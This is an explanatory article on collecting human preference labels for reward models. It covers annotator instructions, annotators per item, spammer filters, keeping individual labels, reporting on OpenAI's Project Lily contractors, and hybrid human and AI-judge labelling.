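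Under a prescriptive instruction, disagreement between annotators indicates that an annotator made a mistake or that the guidelines are inadequate, but under a descriptive instruction it may be what the developer wanted to measure. Low agreement on a descriptive task therefore doesn't prove that the data is bad. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, similarly advise developers to work out how far a task depends on personal beliefs before deciding how to treat disagreement.

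A bare question such as "Which answer is better?" leaves this open. Some annotators will try to guess the company's standard and others will use their own, and the labels won't show which. A developer could instead give prescriptive instructions for accuracy and safety, and ask descriptive questions about tone and length. (Teaching annotators to judge by a particular formula, such as regret, is also prescriptive.)

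Annotators can also record which guideline they applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that this information is usually lost. When two annotators reach opposite verdicts and both applied the same guideline, the guideline's wording is probably unclear. If they applied different guidelines, the guidelines may conflict.

### How many people should judge each item

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, and a developer asks a few of them at random and keeps the majority's choice. The table shows how often the less popular answer, B, wins anyway. The last column shows the reward gap that the Bradley–Terry model would learn from many such majority labels:

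| Annotators per item | B wins if 60% prefer A | B wins if 80% prefer A | Learned gap if 60% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 35% | 10% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 32% | 6% | 0.77 |
| 11 | 25% | 1% | 1.12 |
| 101 | 2% | 0% | 3.8 |

Going from one annotator to three triples the cost but barely reduces the errors when opinion is closely divided. With more annotators, the majority vote identifies the more popular answer more reliably but exaggerates how popular it is. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the true split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, but a reward model trained on the majority votes of 11 annotators learns a gap of 1.12, as if three quarters of people preferred A. Training on all the individual judgements avoids this exaggeration.

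With few annotators, a developer also can't tell real disagreement from a misclick. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) excludes items with fewer than four annotators, because one dissenter out of three may have clicked the wrong button. If each annotator misclicks 1% of the time, exactly one of three will misclick on about 3% of items, but exactly two of four will misclick on only about 0.06%. A 2–2 split is therefore much better evidence of real disagreement than a 2–1 split, though a 3–1 split is still ambiguous.

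A fixed labelling budget forces a choice between more items and more people per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice for evaluation, where a developer wants to know which of two models better matches people's judgements. The researchers fitted a simulator to real collections of labels and used it to compare a model that responds as people do with one whose responses are partly random. They varied the total number of judgements from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500, and looked for combinations that could distinguish the two models with statistical significance (p ≤ 0.05).

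The best design depends mostly on the measure. Accuracy asks whether a model gives the most popular answer, while total variation asks how closely its responses match the full spread of human responses. The table shows the smallest sufficient budget and the best number of judgements per item when the worse model's response pattern is 30% noise:

| Data | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
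| Toxic comments | 2,500 in total, 1 per item | 1,000 in total, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 in total, 1 per item | 500 in total, 80 per item |
| Offensive language in 21 countries | 2,500 in total, 2 per item | 1,000 in total, 140 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, first question | 250 in total, 1 per item | 250 in total, 40 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, third question | 500 in total, 100 per item | 250 in total, 240 per item |

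*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that the usual one to five annotators per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. This advice suits developers who want to measure the range of opinion. For accuracy, one or two annotators per item were best in four of five cases.

Some of the recommended designs are also too extreme to copy. A budget of 1,000 with 140 people per item covers only seven items, and a budget of 250 with 240 people per item covers one. That can work in a simulation, where one formula generates all the items, but a developer would learn little from seven requests about how an assistant handles the rest. Pandita and colleagues couldn't afford to check their results on newly collected data.

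Other simulations suggest larger numbers. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) concludes that a reliable comparison may take 25,000 to 50,000 judgements, and more when the two models are similar. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for the same person judging many items, so one strict person affects all of those items at once. With this change, the best number of judgements per item for the chatbot safety data rose from 40 to 100.

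None of these studies trained a reward model. A reward model has to handle requests that nobody has judged, which is a strong reason to cover many requests. It can also combine judgements on similar pairs, so it may learn that short answers win 60% of the time even if each pair was judged only once. But single judgements can't show which pairs people disagree about. A reasonable compromise is to collect one or a few judgements on most pairs, and ten or more on a smaller sample.

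### Repeats and filters

Asking annotators to repeat a comparison, in the same or different words, measures how often they change their answers. Suppose 50 annotators each judge 20 pairs twice and change their answers 15% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the group's rate of change is about 13% to 17%. For one annotator who changed 3 answers out of 20, it is about 3% to 38%. A modest number of repeats is enough to estimate a dataset's inconsistency, but a poor basis for dismissing individual annotators.

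Developers also often look for bad annotators by checking who disagrees with everyone else, but this can remove careful annotators before careless ones. Suppose most annotators call 80 of 100 conversations safe and the other 20 unsafe. Someone who clicks "safe" every time without reading agrees with the majority on 80. A careful annotator who agrees about the 20 unsafe conversations but considers 30 of the others unsafe too agrees on only 70.

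*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters for removing spammers and found that they often removed people with minority opinions instead. Of the 22 datasets considered, only two still included known spammers, meaning people whose responses had failed quality checks. Spammers made up 15% of annotators in one and 19% in the other. The filters look only at the labels people give, and most spammers' labels looked like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer rather than click at random.

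On the first dataset, which concerned chatbot safety, two of the filters classified annotators more accurately than keeping everyone did, as long as they removed fewer than 10%. On the second, a survey of online workers, no filter was more accurate than keeping everyone, however many annotators it removed. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators this way. Removing more eventually pulled the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators.

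Checks that don't depend on a person's opinions are safer. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or showing signs of rushing, such as giving an answer the same rating on all five qualities. Even these checks can exclude honest people who were briefly distracted.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey and Gauch, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to separate errors from disagreement. Its statistical model keeps systematic differences between groups and removes judgements that look like noise. On artificial data, the model recovered the true labels better than ordinary methods of combining judgements. But the developer has to know which groups matter, and someone who sincerely disagrees with their own group could still look like a bad annotator.

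### Keeping individual labels and reasons

These methods require a record of who gave each judgement. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), major preference datasets either have one annotator per item or combine several annotators' judgements into one label. Without the individual labels, researchers cannot estimate disagreement, try another voting rule or train a personal reward.

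When disagreement reflects real differences between people, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* recommends also collecting repeated judgements, explanations and information about the annotators. An explanation can show that an annotator misread the request, but explanations take time, and people readily explain choices they never made. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) uses written reasons to look for stable habits in how each annotator judges. Developers can't do this if they keep only the winning answer.

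Ali and colleagues tested whether combining labels affects the trained model. An average of 3.1 people had rated each answer, and their ratings differed in about 85% of cases. The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained all seven models on each version:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
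| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and the researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging worked almost as well, even though it also merges everyone's ratings into one number, so the result seems to count mostly against majority voting on a five-point scale. If three people choose 1, 3 and 5, there is no majority, so the method picks one of the ratings at random. That would explain why it did hardly better than keeping one person's rating.

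The amount of data also differed. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 different answers, so keeping every rating probably gave the models more training pairs. Requiring unanimity left perhaps 260 answers, and this small number, rather than the loss of minority views, could explain its poor result.

In a separate test, five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and binary ratings by 0.198. The reduction with five-point ratings was about 22% larger than with binary ratings. However, the researchers created the binary ratings by converting the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, so this test measures the effect of discarding information after collecting it. People might answer differently if they had only two options.

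GPT-4o-mini assigned all these toxicity scores, rating how rude, threatening or disrespectful each answer was from 0 (harmless) to 1 (highly toxic). Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its scores about 85% of the time on average. The scores don't measure usefulness, so a model that politely refused every request would score close to 0.

A better toxicity score does not show that a model represents its annotators better. If half of the annotators find a joke harmless and half find it toxic, a training method that removes the joke gets the better score, though it satisfies only half of them. To test representation, researchers would have to ask people from each group whether they prefer the new answers.

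### Project Lily

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported, based on leaked internal documents, that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticise the replies (Cox, 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'*). According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which covers the same investigation, reviewers first summarise what the user was trying to achieve, and then rate several versions of the reply from 1 to 7. They also see a summary of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT.

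The summary of intent makes reviewers think about what the user wanted but didn't say. It could also help explain disagreements. If two reviewers rate a reply differently and their summaries differ too, they probably understood the request differently. If the summaries match, the disagreement more likely comes from taste or values. The reports don't say whether OpenAI uses the summaries this way, or how it turns the ratings into a reward.

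Some of the instructions in the documents tell reviewers to steer ChatGPT towards restrained, professional language, with less flattery and fewer emojis. But one contractor said the guidelines often change and have sometimes contradicted one another, according to IBTimes Australia. Ratings from different weeks may therefore reflect different standards, so a developer should store the guideline version with each rating.

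Using real conversations also puts users' privacy at risk. OpenAI removes names and contact details first, but admits that its filter can miss personal information. It includes conversations from Free, Plus and Pro users unless they change a setting.

A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors had lost their jobs for having AI do their work. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor said that people use AI "all the time". The instructions tell supervisors not to trust AI-detection software and to look instead for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

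A few saboteurs have a fairly small effect. If 2% of labels are deliberately wrong, a true reward gap of 2 is estimated as about 1.86. Secret use of AI may be worse. Contractors who consult the same model will share its biases and agree with one another, so a filter based on agreement would tend to keep them and remove people who did the work themselves.

### Replacing some of the annotators

A developer who openly uses an AI judge at least knows where the labels came from. The judge costs much less than a person, and because it doesn't get tired, its labels have less random inconsistency. Some AI judges also detect swapped choices far more reliably than people do, though they change their answers easily under pressure. But any bias in the judge becomes a systematic error across the whole dataset, and sampling one model many times doesn't reveal what many different people think.

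In *Hybrid Preferences*, Lester James Miranda and colleagues proposed predicting which comparisons would benefit most from human judgement, sending only those to people, and leaving the rest to an AI judge. Suppose a human comparison costs $5 and an AI one costs a cent. One human judgement on each of 10,000 pairs costs $50,000. For almost the same money, the AI judge can label 8,000 pairs for $80, and five people can judge each of the other 2,000. The developer then learns something about how much people disagree on those 2,000 pairs, which one judgement per pair cannot show.

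Choosing which 2,000 pairs to send to people is difficult. The judge's confidence is a poor guide, since it is often high on pairs that people disagree about. A distributional reward model can help a little, but it still predicts disagreement unreliably. Developers can also send people all the pairs on certain subjects, such as medical advice or politics.

Some of the human labeling budget should go to pairs chosen at random, because otherwise nobody will notice where the judge is confidently wrong. If people overrule the judge on 25% of 500 random pairs, the rate for the whole dataset is probably between 21% and 29%. The developer can then check what the overruled pairs have in common. If the judge usually chose the longer answer and people usually chose the shorter one, collecting more labels from the same judge would reinforce the mistake.
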